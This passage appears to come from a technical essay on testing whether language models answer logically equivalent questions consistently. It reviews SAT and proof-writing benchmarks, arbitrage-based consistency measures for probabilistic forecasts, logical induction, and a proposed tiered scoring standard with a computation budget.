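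GPT-5's trouble with formulas depended on the kind of formula as well as the number of variables. On pairs of 2-SAT formulas, it did well even at 50 variables, the largest size tested. On 3-SAT, it scored 0.35 at 50 variables, and only about 20% of its runs finished. This fits the idea that harder kinds of problem cause more failures, but 3-SAT formulas also have longer clauses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harder search.

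### The dip in the middle

Random 3-SAT formulas can be made easier or harder without changing the number of variables, by changing the number of clauses per variable. Nearly every formula is satisfiable when this ratio is well below around 4.27, and almost none is when it is well above. Solvers take longest near that point because they can't quickly find either a solution or a contradiction.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, asked models to find a satisfying assignment or report that none existed. Accuracy was high on both sides of the threshold and fell to about 10% near it for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better near the threshold than the other models did away from it.

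The models' accuracy dips near the threshold, where solvers also struggle, but a model that never searched could produce the same dip. Far below the threshold, formulas have many solutions, so a guess often works. Far above it, "unsatisfiable" is nearly always right, and a model can recognize these formulas by their large number of clauses. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that models may be using this kind of cue. They also found that most models did better on formulas with more solutions, whether or not the formula was near the threshold, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. R1's written reasoning included trying a value, reaching a contradiction and backtracking, though it sometimes gave up too early or failed to undo an assignment.

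The formulas had at most 10 variables, so a truth table of at most 1,024 rows would have settled any of them. At 75 variables, Zhang and colleagues found instead that most of their models called formulas satisfiable at every density, so the models' accuracy fell towards zero as the number of clauses rose and did not recover.

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured difficulty more directly, by counting the decisions a solver made on each formula. Models' accuracy tended to fall as this count rose. However, the formulas had 3 to 16 variables, with four clauses per variable, so those that took more decisions were generally also longer.

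They also gave each formula in four equivalent formats, and counted a verdict as right only if the model was also right about a nearly identical formula with the opposite answer. Moving from mathematical notation to a story about friends choosing cookies lowered DeepSeek R1's score from 78% to 41% but raised o3-mini's from 63% to 79%. The solver's work was the same in both formats, so the amount of search can't explain these changes.

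### Writing out the refutation

Jiang and Cai (2026) argued in *Beyond Clause Count* that researchers should use proof complexity to explain why models fail on unsatisfiable formulas, because the number of clauses is a poor guide to how hard a formula is to refute. They gave models Tseitin formulas, the ones about panels and corridor lights, built on graphs with different structures. Some kinds were much harder for models than others, even when the formulas had the same number of clauses. Verma points out that the number of variables, input length and clause width still varied, so any of these could explain the difference.

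*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) seems to offer stronger support. It tests models on writing proofs instead of giving verdicts, so they can't pass by guessing yes or no. In one task, the model must prove a given conclusion in each of 300 propositional logic problems. It must justify every inference by naming at most five earlier formulas that the inference follows from, and a SAT solver checks each one.

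Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 72% of the conclusions, GPT-5.2 53%, Claude Opus 4.5 44%, o3 22% and GPT-4o 1%. The leading models did very well on long chains of dependencies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 also proved every De Bruijn formula, a family whose proofs grow linearly with formula size. Models scored much lower, all below 40%, on Tseitin formulas, subset-cardinality problems and a version of the pigeonhole principle.

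A subset-cardinality problem hides a simple count. Suppose four volunteers are to run three stalls at a school fair:

| Volunteer | Stalls they can run |
|---|---|
| Ana | books, cakes |
| Ben | books, plants |
| Cal | plants |
| Dee | plants, cakes |

Each volunteer must work on at least half of the stalls they can run, and each stall may take at most half of the people who can run it. Each of the four volunteers therefore needs at least one place, so they need at least four places in total. Two people can run the book stall, three the plant stall and two the cake stall, so each stall can take only one person, and there are only three places.

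Large problems of this kind need very long resolution proofs, but *MaxSAT Resolution and Subcube Sums* (2020) gives linear-size proofs in another system. So three of the hardest families for models are also hard for resolution, as we would expect if models failed more often on problems with long resolution proofs.

But the problems in the test don't need long proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou made sure each had a resolution proof of under 300 steps, and most had one under 150. Some of the easier families also contained larger problems. The exponential growth these families are known for hardly matters at this size.

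A more likely explanation is that the proof language has no numbers. A model can't write "four places are needed and only three exist" as a step, so it has to translate the count into statements about particular volunteers and stalls. It also has to work out the count from formulas that use labels like A7 and never mention a fair. A yes-or-no question about the volunteers in plain English would require neither. The low scores therefore show that models have trouble writing proofs in this language, but not that they would have equal trouble recognising the equivalence.

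Models can sometimes recover the hidden structure. In over a dozen of the 70 graph-colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 recognised that the unlabelled formulas described a graph and three colours. In one, it found four points all joined to each other, which rules out a three-colouring, and based its proof on them. This is a reason to classify a pair by the fastest available method, though a fair computation budget should include the work of noticing that the method applies.

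### Trivial mistakes in long proofs

Many of the failed proofs contained elementary errors. GPT-5.2 inferred $A_{15}$ from "$A_{16}$ or $A_{15}$". Gemini 3.1 inferred $A_4$ from $A_{10}$ and "if $A_4$ then $A_{10}$", which is like inferring that it is raining because the ground is wet.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou then tested nine leading models on faulty steps from their own proofs. They took one such step from each proof that had any and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. In every case the model said it didn't and gave a counterexample. The counterexamples matter because a model that said no to everything would also have rejected every faulty step.

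So each model had accepted an inference while writing a proof and rejected the same inference when asked about it alone. This contradiction concerns a single step and takes almost no computation to avoid. A human mathematician might also make such a slip, but most of these models had made dozens.

As with chains of equivalences, small error rates add up over a long proof. If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, independently, it will complete a 150-step proof without a mistake only 47% of the time. This happens even if every step is easy and the model doesn't have to search for anything. The falling scores on long 2-SAT loops may have the same cause.

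This complicates excusing a model because a problem takes a lot of computation. If a model fails to find a long proof, its limited computation may be a good excuse. If it finds the right approach but then invalidly infers $A_{15}$ from "$A_{16}$ or $A_{15}$", the computation needed for the whole proof doesn't excuse that step. A tester who can see the model's reasoning can ask about individual steps to find out which kind of failure occurred.

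### Hard for solvers, but not for models

Verma designed the most direct test of whether proof difficulty explains model failures, using the unsatisfiable formulas for the two layouts of buildings described earlier. The two sets of formulas have nearly the same number of clauses per variable and maximum clause length, but those for the well-connected buildings are harder to refute by resolution than those for the ladders. If proof difficulty caused the failures, models would do better on the ladders.

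Verma gave 243 formulas to each of three models and asked for a verdict. The table shows the percentage they got right, counting a missing verdict as wrong.

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Panels, well-connected | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Panels, ladder | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Lockers (three formulas) | 100 | 33 | 100 |

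Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on the ladders and Mistral did 17 points better, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. Pooled, the models did 1.7 points better on the ladders, which is well within chance variation. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, models were slightly more likely to be right on those that required more work from the solver.

Most of the scores on unsatisfiable formulas are below the 50% expected from random guessing. Llama 4 got every random unsatisfiable formula wrong and every satisfiable one right, and it almost never failed to give a verdict, so it must have called all of them satisfiable. The differences between the layouts may therefore reflect what makes a model answer "unsatisfiable" more than how well it reasons. Mistral scored low on satisfiable formulas because it gave no verdict on 58% of them.

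Both layouts belong in tier 3 because adding equations settles them, so the tiers proposed earlier don't predict a gap between them. The lockers also belong in tier 3, since a program can settle them by counting. No special method of this kind works on the random unsatisfiable formulas, which would go in tier 4 unless two nested suppositions were enough to refute them. Every model had its worst or nearly its worst results on these formulas. That fits sorting by the fastest method better than sorting by solver conflicts, but the random formulas also had more than twice as many clauses per variable, so the models may have done worse because the formulas were longer.

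### Renaming the lockers

Llama 3.3's perfect score on the lockers is weak evidence that it can count pupils and lockers, because its accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% when Verma rewrote the formulas. Verma took the formulas for three to seven lockers and made 15 new versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest resolution proof.

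Llama 4's accuracy went from 0% on the original formulas to 6.7% on the new versions. If we pair each original with its new version, Llama 3.3 has a violation rate of about 93% and Llama 4 has one of about 7%. Llama 4 scores far better by this measure because it gave the same wrong answer on nearly every pair, and its consistent accuracy is zero.

Llama 3.3 had probably learned to recognise the usual way of writing these formulas. Verma also tested satisfiable formulas that resemble them, and Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of these unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. The difference is too small to show that recognition explains everything. The experiment also changed names and order together, so it doesn't show which change lowered performance.

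Given this result, a deep pair needs a tier 1 control, like the one described earlier for the distributive law. A difficult rewrite of a formula usually also changes its names, order and length, and any of these changes could cause a failure. If the model fails on the control too, the tester has found a tier 1 fault and learned nothing about the harder equivalence.

### Thinking longer about the wrong problems

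A model might reason for longer on a hard formula, even if it still gets the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that answers generally got longer as the number of solver decisions increased, and Hazra and colleagues found that R1 wrote more near the threshold. This pattern largely disappeared in Verma's tests, where size and density were nearly fixed.

With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra used a median of 8,385 tokens on the well-connected buildings and 9,998 on the ladders, which are easier for the solver. With double the limit and larger formulas, the medians were 19,976 and 17,889, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model used the most tokens on random unsatisfiable formulas, which were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for the solver. At the lower limit, it used all 16,384 tokens on every one of these that it answered.

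These medians leave out answers that reached the cap, and token counts only roughly measure how much computation a model does. The medians also don't show that Nemotron used its tokens badly, because nobody tested whether more tokens on the harder formulas would have helped. But a tester can't assume that a model will use more tokens on problems that need more computation.

### How far Verma's result reaches

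The 51-fold difference in solver conflicts comes from formulas with about 60 variables. The models were given smaller formulas, with 12 to 24 variables for the panels. At those sizes, the well-connected buildings caused only about 3.5 times as many conflicts as the ladders (medians of 113 and 33 at 24 variables). Such a modest difference in proof difficulty might have too small an effect to detect among the other things that affect a model's answer.

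Larger formulas would have given a clearer contrast for the solver, but models do so badly on them that there would be little accuracy to compare. Any study of this kind needs formulas large enough for proofs to differ in how much computation they take, and models good enough to solve at least some of those formulas.

The models also gave only verdicts, so some of their right answers may have been guesses. The study covered only three models, from two families, after Verma excluded a fourth that failed to give a verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas. I think the study shows that solver conflicts poorly predict these models' errors on small formulas. It doesn't show whether they would better predict stronger models' errors on large ones.

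Newer models will probably get different results. In the proof-writing test, o3 scored 22% and Gemini 3.1 scored 72%. None of these studies covers the leading models of autumn 2026. In October, an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT itself. The failures on formulas with 25 variables come from particular models and are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

### Programs and theorem statements

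Two programs are equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input, and no method can decide this for every pair. In 2025 Anjiang Wei and colleagues published EquiBench, which tests whether models can tell if two programs are equivalent, using 2,400 pairs in four programming languages. In the two hardest categories, the best models got 63.8% and 76.2% right, when guessing would get 50%. Models often judged by how similar the programs looked. This strategy fails on pairs that look alike but behave differently and on pairs that look different but behave the same, and a tester needs both kinds to detect it.

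When a model translates a theorem into Lean, a tester may want to check whether the translation means the same thing as a reference version. Logical equivalence is too loose a standard for this, because any two statements provable from the same axioms are equivalent given those axioms. A Lean version of Pythagoras' theorem would therefore count as a correct translation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Qi Liu and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 with a measure called BEq. It counts two statements as equivalent if a program can derive each from the other using only a restricted set of proof moves. The restriction stops the program from proving one statement without using the other. If the program succeeds, the statements are equivalent, but it can also fail on equivalent statements because its search is too weak.

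The limit on computation helps make the standard useful here, because every pair of proved theorems would pass without a limit, and harmless rewordings would fail under a very tight one. A tester who uses such a measure should state the permitted moves and the search limit, as with the tiers, since a different limit could change the verdict on the same pair.

### Excusing failures without predicting them

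For one-step laws, the amount of computation an equivalence takes poorly predicted which pairs models would fail, and the evidence on deeper reformulations suggests the same. Changing a problem's length, names, order or format can change a model's answers even when the solver's work stays the same or nearly so. The one study that varied the solver's work while keeping problem size nearly fixed found no consistent effect.

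Whether to excuse a failure depends on whether the model had a method that would have worked within its computation budget. If a model's budget allows it to follow about 100 implications, lack of computation doesn't excuse missing the contradiction in a 100-clause loop, even if most other models miss it too. Failing to refute a large random formula without a solver is more excusable, even if some other model guesses the answer.

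A tester shouldn't move a pair to a higher tier just because models do badly on it, since that would excuse the weaknesses the test is meant to find.

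## Equivalence tests for probabilities

A model that answers in probabilities will rarely give exactly the same answer to two equivalent questions. If it puts the chance of rain at 60% under one wording and 59% under another, the gap is too small to count as a fault, but a gap between 60% and 10% would be one. A tester has to decide how large a gap matters, and then whether a model with limited computation should have avoided it.

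### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tried their consistency checks on three tasks, the first of which was chess. Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change who should win. Across 200,000 such positions, the engine's ratings of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

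Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that bred positions to maximise the disagreement found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, so a low failure rate can mean that the tester didn't look hard for failures.

The second task was forecasting, where nobody can check the answers until the events happen. The table gives the share of tests whose violation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.2.

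| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation should add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of a question should get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A sports record should never get worse over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Asking the same question four times produced less than a fifth as many large gaps as rewording it, so noise explains only a small part of the second row. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering cut its negation failures to 2.9%, but its failures on rewordings rose to 17.3%.

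In the third task, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the testers changed the suspect's criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. This check uses an ordering (a worse record should not help a suspect get bail) rather than an equivalence.

### What a gap is worth

A fixed cutoff such as 0.2 treats the difference between 60% and 50% the same as the difference between 11% and 1%, although in the second pair one estimate is eleven times the other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against both answers. Such a profit is known in finance as arbitrage, and a set of bets that loses whatever happens is known in philosophy as a Dutch book.

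Suppose the model's probabilities are prices in a market, and a trader may move any price. If the trader moves a price from $a$ to $p$, the market pays $\ln p - \ln a$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-a)$ if it doesn't. A negative amount is a loss. Now let the model price two equivalent questions at $a$ and $b$, and let the trader move both prices to $p$. The total profit is

$$2\ln p - \ln(ab) \quad \text{if the event happens,}$$

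$$2\ln(1-p) - \ln\big((1-a)(1-b)\big) \quad \text{if it doesn't.}$$

Raising $p$ increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sqrt{ab}}{\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{\sqrt{ab}}{\sqrt{ab} + \sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}}.$$

Substituting this $p$ into the first line cancels the $\ln(ab)$ and leaves the guaranteed profit:

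$$V(a,b) = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{ab} + \sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\right).$$

The trader can't do better by choosing two different final prices. If their product is $p^2$, the trader earns the same as with both prices at $p$ when the event happens, and less when it doesn't.

For 0.60 against 0.50, the square roots are 0.5477 and 0.4472, which add up to 0.9949, and the profit is about 0.010. For 0.05 against 0.01, the square roots are 0.0224 and 0.9698, which add up to 0.9922, and the profit is about 0.016.

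The second gap is smaller but costs more, because this market rewards ratios. Going from 1% to 5% makes the event five times as likely, while going from 50% to 60% makes it only a fifth more likely. When $a$ and $b$ are close to some value $m$, the profit is roughly

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{4m(1-m)}.$$

The denominator is 1 at $m = 0.5$ and about 0.12 at $m = 0.03$, so the same gap counts for more when the probabilities are small. This suits many decisions. For example, a town's expected flood damage is five times as high if the probability of a flood is 5% as it is if the probability is 1%.

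Paleka and colleagues count a pair as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match the profit from a forecaster who gives one of the two main American parties a 50% chance of winning an election and the other a 60% chance.

Other betting rules give different results. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) keep the prices fixed and limit the trader to a total stake of 1. Given a pair of equivalent questions, the trader puts half the stake on the cheaper one and half against the more expensive one, and is certain to win half the difference in price.

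| Prices | Profit when prices move | Profit at fixed prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 and 0 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The two measures rank the first two pairs differently, so a tester has to choose a measure in advance. In the last row, a model that rounds to whole percentages might report 0.6% as 1% and 0.4% as 0%, and would then fail the 0.01 threshold only because of rounding. Asking for more decimal places avoids this.

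The measures also behave differently along a chain of equivalent statements. Suppose a model's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60 over ten links, one percentage point at a time. At fixed prices, each link is worth 0.005, and the ten links add up to 0.050, the same value as comparing the two ends. When prices move, each link is worth only about 0.0001, far below the threshold, but comparing the two ends gives a value that reaches it. A tester who uses the second measure should therefore compare the ends directly.

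### Results for forecasters

Paleka and colleagues wrote ten kinds of check. One requires equal probabilities for equivalent questions, and others cover negation, "and", "or" and conditional probability. They drew questions from prediction markets and news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 56% of the equivalent pairs from markets and 53% of those from news. For negation pairs, the rates were 58% and 52%. A language model wrote the pairs and another model call screened them, so some may not have been exactly equivalent. Random variation also raises these rates, because any gap gives the trader a profit.

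More recent models still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit at fixed prices ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

For GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical across five runs, so noise wasn't the main cause of its inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the inconsistency worse. It almost disappeared when the model got all 14 questions in one prompt, so much of it evidently came from answering each question separately.

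Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, came closer to a pure equivalence test by asking small models about the same statement as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities for the two versions differed by more than 50 percentage points on 13.3% of statements, which gave a profit above 0.25 at fixed prices. Its inconsistencies were concentrated on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, and it was almost perfectly consistent on capital cities.

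### Consistency and accuracy

Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation depended heavily on the check. On market questions, it was 0.92 for a check on conditional probability and 0.57 for equivalent pairs. On news questions, it was 0.71 and 0.13. For negation on news questions, it was −0.36, so more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

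Consistency and accuracy are positively correlated partly because stronger models do better at both. Andrews and Sarkar also found that the rankings of models by consistency and by accuracy nearly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The models differed a hundredfold in consistency, but their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts consistent by adjusting them to remove the trader's profit. This reduced violations on the checks they had adjusted for, but didn't reliably reduce violations on other checks or improve accuracy.

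A little algebra suggests why. Let $y$ be the outcome and $m$ the average of $a$ and $b$. Then

$$(a-y)^2 + (b-y)^2 = 2(m-y)^2 + \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}.$$

Replacing both answers with their average therefore improves the total score by $(a-b)^2/2$, whatever the outcome. For answers of 0.60 and 0.50, the improvement is only 0.005 across the two questions. One of the two answers always gets worse, because averaging moves it away from the outcome. If the tester scores only the original question, averaging may therefore worsen the score.

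When related forecasts conflict, working out which has the better support improves accuracy more than moving them to the nearest consistent set. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts by GPT-5.1 and revise the forecasts together. This cut consistency violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8%. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's revisions improved it by only 2.7%.

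Training a model to forecast better doesn't fix every kind of inconsistency either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), such training reduced the trader's profits on Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15% overall, but made the model less consistent on the negation check.

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes every equivalence and negation check, just as a model that always says yes passes every equivalent pair. When Dragonevskiy trained a small model to leave a trader no profit, some runs ended up answering nearly 50% to everything, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy mostly fixed this.

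### An opponent with limited computation

The trader's profit depends on the size of the gap between the two answers, but not on how hard the equivalence is to see. The trader makes 0.010 from answers of 0.60 and 0.50 whether the two questions are rewordings of a question about rain or come from the school's two rule books.

The classical theory of Dutch books has the same defect. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities obeys the laws of probability exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't to make a Dutch book against them. To be safe from every possible bookmaker, a reasoner would have to be logically omniscient.

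The remedy is to set a limit on the bookmaker's computation and count each inconsistency in proportion to the guaranteed profit the bookmaker could find within that limit. Any bookmaker can see that the two wordings about rain are equivalent, so a gap between their probabilities counts in full. If no bookmaker within the limit can prove that the rule books agree, a gap of the same size doesn't count. It counts in full once someone supplies a proof that the bookmaker has time to check.

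Dragonevskiy grades opponents by the number of statements they may combine in one bet. For any fixed number, a program can find the best bet in polynomial time. With no limit, checking that prices leave no winning bet is NP-complete.

The tester has to choose the opponent before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise, as MacFie (2017) describes in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, any polynomial-time method of pricing bets on whether formulas are satisfiable can be beaten by some polynomial-time opponent, by more than a fixed amount on infinitely many input sizes, unless P = NP. So a tester can't reasonably demand that a model withstand every opponent that is as fast as the model.

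### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the most developed theory of this kind. It describes a reasoner that revises its probabilities each day as a slow theorem prover outputs proofs.

- On day $n$, the reasoner posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for each statement $\varphi$. A share in $\varphi$ is worth 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it is false.
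- A trader is a program that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. It must run in time polynomial in $n$.
- A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. "Possible" means compatible with what the theorem prover has published so far.

A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion.

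For equivalences, suppose a program can write out pairs of statements $A_n$ and $B_n$ in time polynomial in $n$, and each pair is provably equivalent. Then the criterion guarantees that

$$\mathbb{P}_n(A_n) - \mathbb{P}_n(B_n) \to 0.$$

If the price gap kept rising above one cent, a trader could buy the cheaper statement and sell the more expensive one each time. Once the theorem prover confirmed that the two were equivalent, the holdings would cancel out and the trader would keep the difference in price. The trader could make unlimited profit at little risk by waiting for each confirmation before betting again.

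The trader has to produce the pairs but doesn't have to prove them equivalent. For example, a publisher's program might write a blue rule book every year and turn it into a red one through thousands of small changes that preserve equivalence. Anyone who saw only the books might be unable to prove that this year's two are equivalent, but a reasoner that satisfied the criterion would learn to assign them similar probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

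A tester can't apply the criterion directly, because its guarantees hold only in the long run. A reasoner can satisfy it and still assign absurd probabilities to any finite number of pairs, so no finite test could show that a model violates it. The known algorithm wastes computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, which a tester would want when setting a budget. A model that answers each question in a new conversation also has no earlier days to learn from.

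*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. Its agent faces a series of decisions and estimates the reward of each option it picks. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If an efficient strategy keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may continue to reject it only if the actual rewards fall short of those predictions. Such an agent avoids Dutch books in the limit.

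In one of their examples, an agent chooses between 0.6 for certain and the value of the $10^{100}$th binary digit of $\pi$. The only guidance from standard decision theory is to calculate the digit. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, their agent learns from many similar offers to take the 0.6. They argue that no theory could specify how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. The tester therefore has to choose the computing budget, since neither theory supplies one.

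### When nobody is betting

The measures don't depend on a market, so they apply to a language model's probabilities even though these aren't prices and nobody is trading against them. At fixed prices, the trader's profit equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by how far the forecast that moves furthest has to move. Answers of 0.60 and 0.50 give a profit of 0.05 because moving each 0.05 toward the other makes them agree.

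In the other measure, the payments are differences in the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy equal to the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Replacing both 0.60 and 0.50 with 0.55 improves the total score by 0.010 whether or not it rains, so the trader's profit is the accuracy the model lost by being inconsistent. This inconsistency can matter even when no one is trying to exploit the model. For example, whether a town builds a flood wall might depend on how an official worded the question.

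A better objection is that wording can be evidence. Dragonevskiy considers a model trained on two groups of authors who disagree about a fact and write in different styles. The best prediction of the next word then depends on the style, so the model gives different probabilities for the same fact when it is worded differently. These probabilities correctly predict what those authors would write, but they are a mistake as answers to a user, because the user's choice of words has no bearing on the fact.

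That reply works only if the wording is irrelevant. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" to a question about a stock made the forecasts less consistent, but they concede that a person's optimism might have some basis. If a tester adds such a remark to only one of two equivalent questions, the model may reasonably answer them differently, and the pair shouldn't count against it.

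## Setting and scoring a cost-graded standard

A bookmaker with limited computation can profit only from the inconsistencies it has time to find. A test of yes-or-no answers can apply the same limit, counting an inconsistency as a fault only if the model had the means to avoid it. The following standard is a proposal for doing that, and it has six steps:

1. Publish the list of methods that measure cost.
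2. Publish a budget, based on the model's tools, its token allowance and its intended use.
3. Use the methods to sort the pairs into the five tiers.
4. Measure the noise floor and subtract it from the violation rate in each tier.
5. Report what remains, tier by tier, as a curve.
6. Combine the tiers into a single score, if anyone needs one.

The tester should finish the first three steps, and choose any weights for the sixth, before seeing any answers, because the choice of measure can decide the result. Artemov and Kuznets point out that their own feasibility tests become trivial if one counts every proof as size 1.

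### Setting the budget

The budget specifies which methods a model should be able to use on a pair, and for how many steps. Suppose the school's assistant program can write 16,000 tokens per answer and has no solver. If one written step takes about 40 tokens, and the tester allows another 120 for reading and false starts, each step uses 160 tokens and the budget is 100 steps. That covers the chain of 20 rules but not a chain of 20,000. The tester can check the figure of 40 by telling a model which procedure to follow and counting the tokens it writes per step. The budget shouldn't depend on whether the model gets the right answer, because weak models would then be held to a more lenient standard.

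Answers that run out of tokens can be hard to spot. When Verma capped the length of a reasoning model's answers, the service running the model never reported cutting one short. Verma treated an answer as cut off if it had used at least 95% of the cap, and 45 of 171 answers had. On a pair within the budget, running out of tokens is a failure but not a contradiction, so the tester should report it separately.

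Tools also change the budget. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs and asked for proofs in a format that software could check. The checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs. When the models could see which steps had failed and revise them, it accepted 80%, and over 97% for the two strongest models. Some models rely on the software more than others. On 146 pairs that GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both proved, Sol left about 7% of the program code to a solver, while Luna left 77%. A tester should therefore test the system that users will get, with the same tools switched on.

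The standard's computation budget has to be at least large enough for the model's intended use. If a company sells a program for comparing rule books, the budget has to cover comparing rule books, however few tokens the company allows the program. Otherwise the company could lower the standard by allowing fewer tokens.

The tester should also state whether the model sees both questions at once. If the model fails a pair in separate conversations, the tester can then show it both questions and ask whether they must have the same answer. If the model says yes and explains why, it understood the equivalence and made a mistake on one of the questions.

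### Subtracting the noise

The noise floor needs to be measured separately in each tier, because a model that is nearly undecided on the harder questions may change its answers to them more often.

Repeating the question can't show whether the logic of a rewrite caused the remaining failures, since any edit might have caused them. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Harmlessly rewording a sentence changed 14.1%, which is too close to 14.9% to attribute the changes to gender bias. To make the comparison fair, their method has the rewording change about as much text as the edit under study. Sometimes an effect survives this comparison. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) checked whether the probabilities that models gave for a statement being true and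 being false added up to 1, and found larger discrepancies there than between matched paraphrases for every model it tested.

A tester should subtract only the noise from repeats. Changing an answer because of a harmless rewording is a tier 1 fault, so subtracting the rewording rate too would discount the least excusable failures. The rewording rate helps explain failures in the higher tiers. To check whether a law of logic causes more failures than rewording does, Yang and colleagues suggest resampling the original questions at random with replacement and recalculating the difference. After a thousand resamples, the tester can see how often the difference disappears.

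### Two models with the same total

Suppose two models each violate 149 of 1,000 pairs and have a noise floor of 2% in every tier. The "excess" is the violation rate minus 2%.

| Tier | Pairs | Model A violates | Excess | Model B violates | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 24 (6%) | 4% | 60 (15%) | 13% |
| 2 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 8% | 36 (12%) | 10% |
| 3 | 200 | 50 (25%) | 23% | 30 (15%) | 13% |
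| 4 | 100 | 45 (45%) | 43% | 23 (23%) | 21% |

The total doesn't show a large difference between A and B. A's failure rate rises steeply with cost, as it would if A handled simple equivalences well and ran out of computation on the rest. B fails about one pair in eight even when only the names or the order have changed, and extra cost makes little difference until tier 4. The curves alone don't prove that A is running out of computation, because questions in the higher tiers may also be longer. The matched controls would have to rule that out.

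Some of the differences between the models are also too small to trust. If the pairs are independent, the 9-point gap in tier 1 has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the 22-point gap in tier 4 has a margin of about 13. The gap in tier 2 is 2 points with a margin of 5, so we can't tell from this test which model is better there.

Someone choosing between the models may still want one number. If $e_t$ is the excess in tier $t$ and $w_t$ is the weight that the tester gives that tier, the weighted mean excess is

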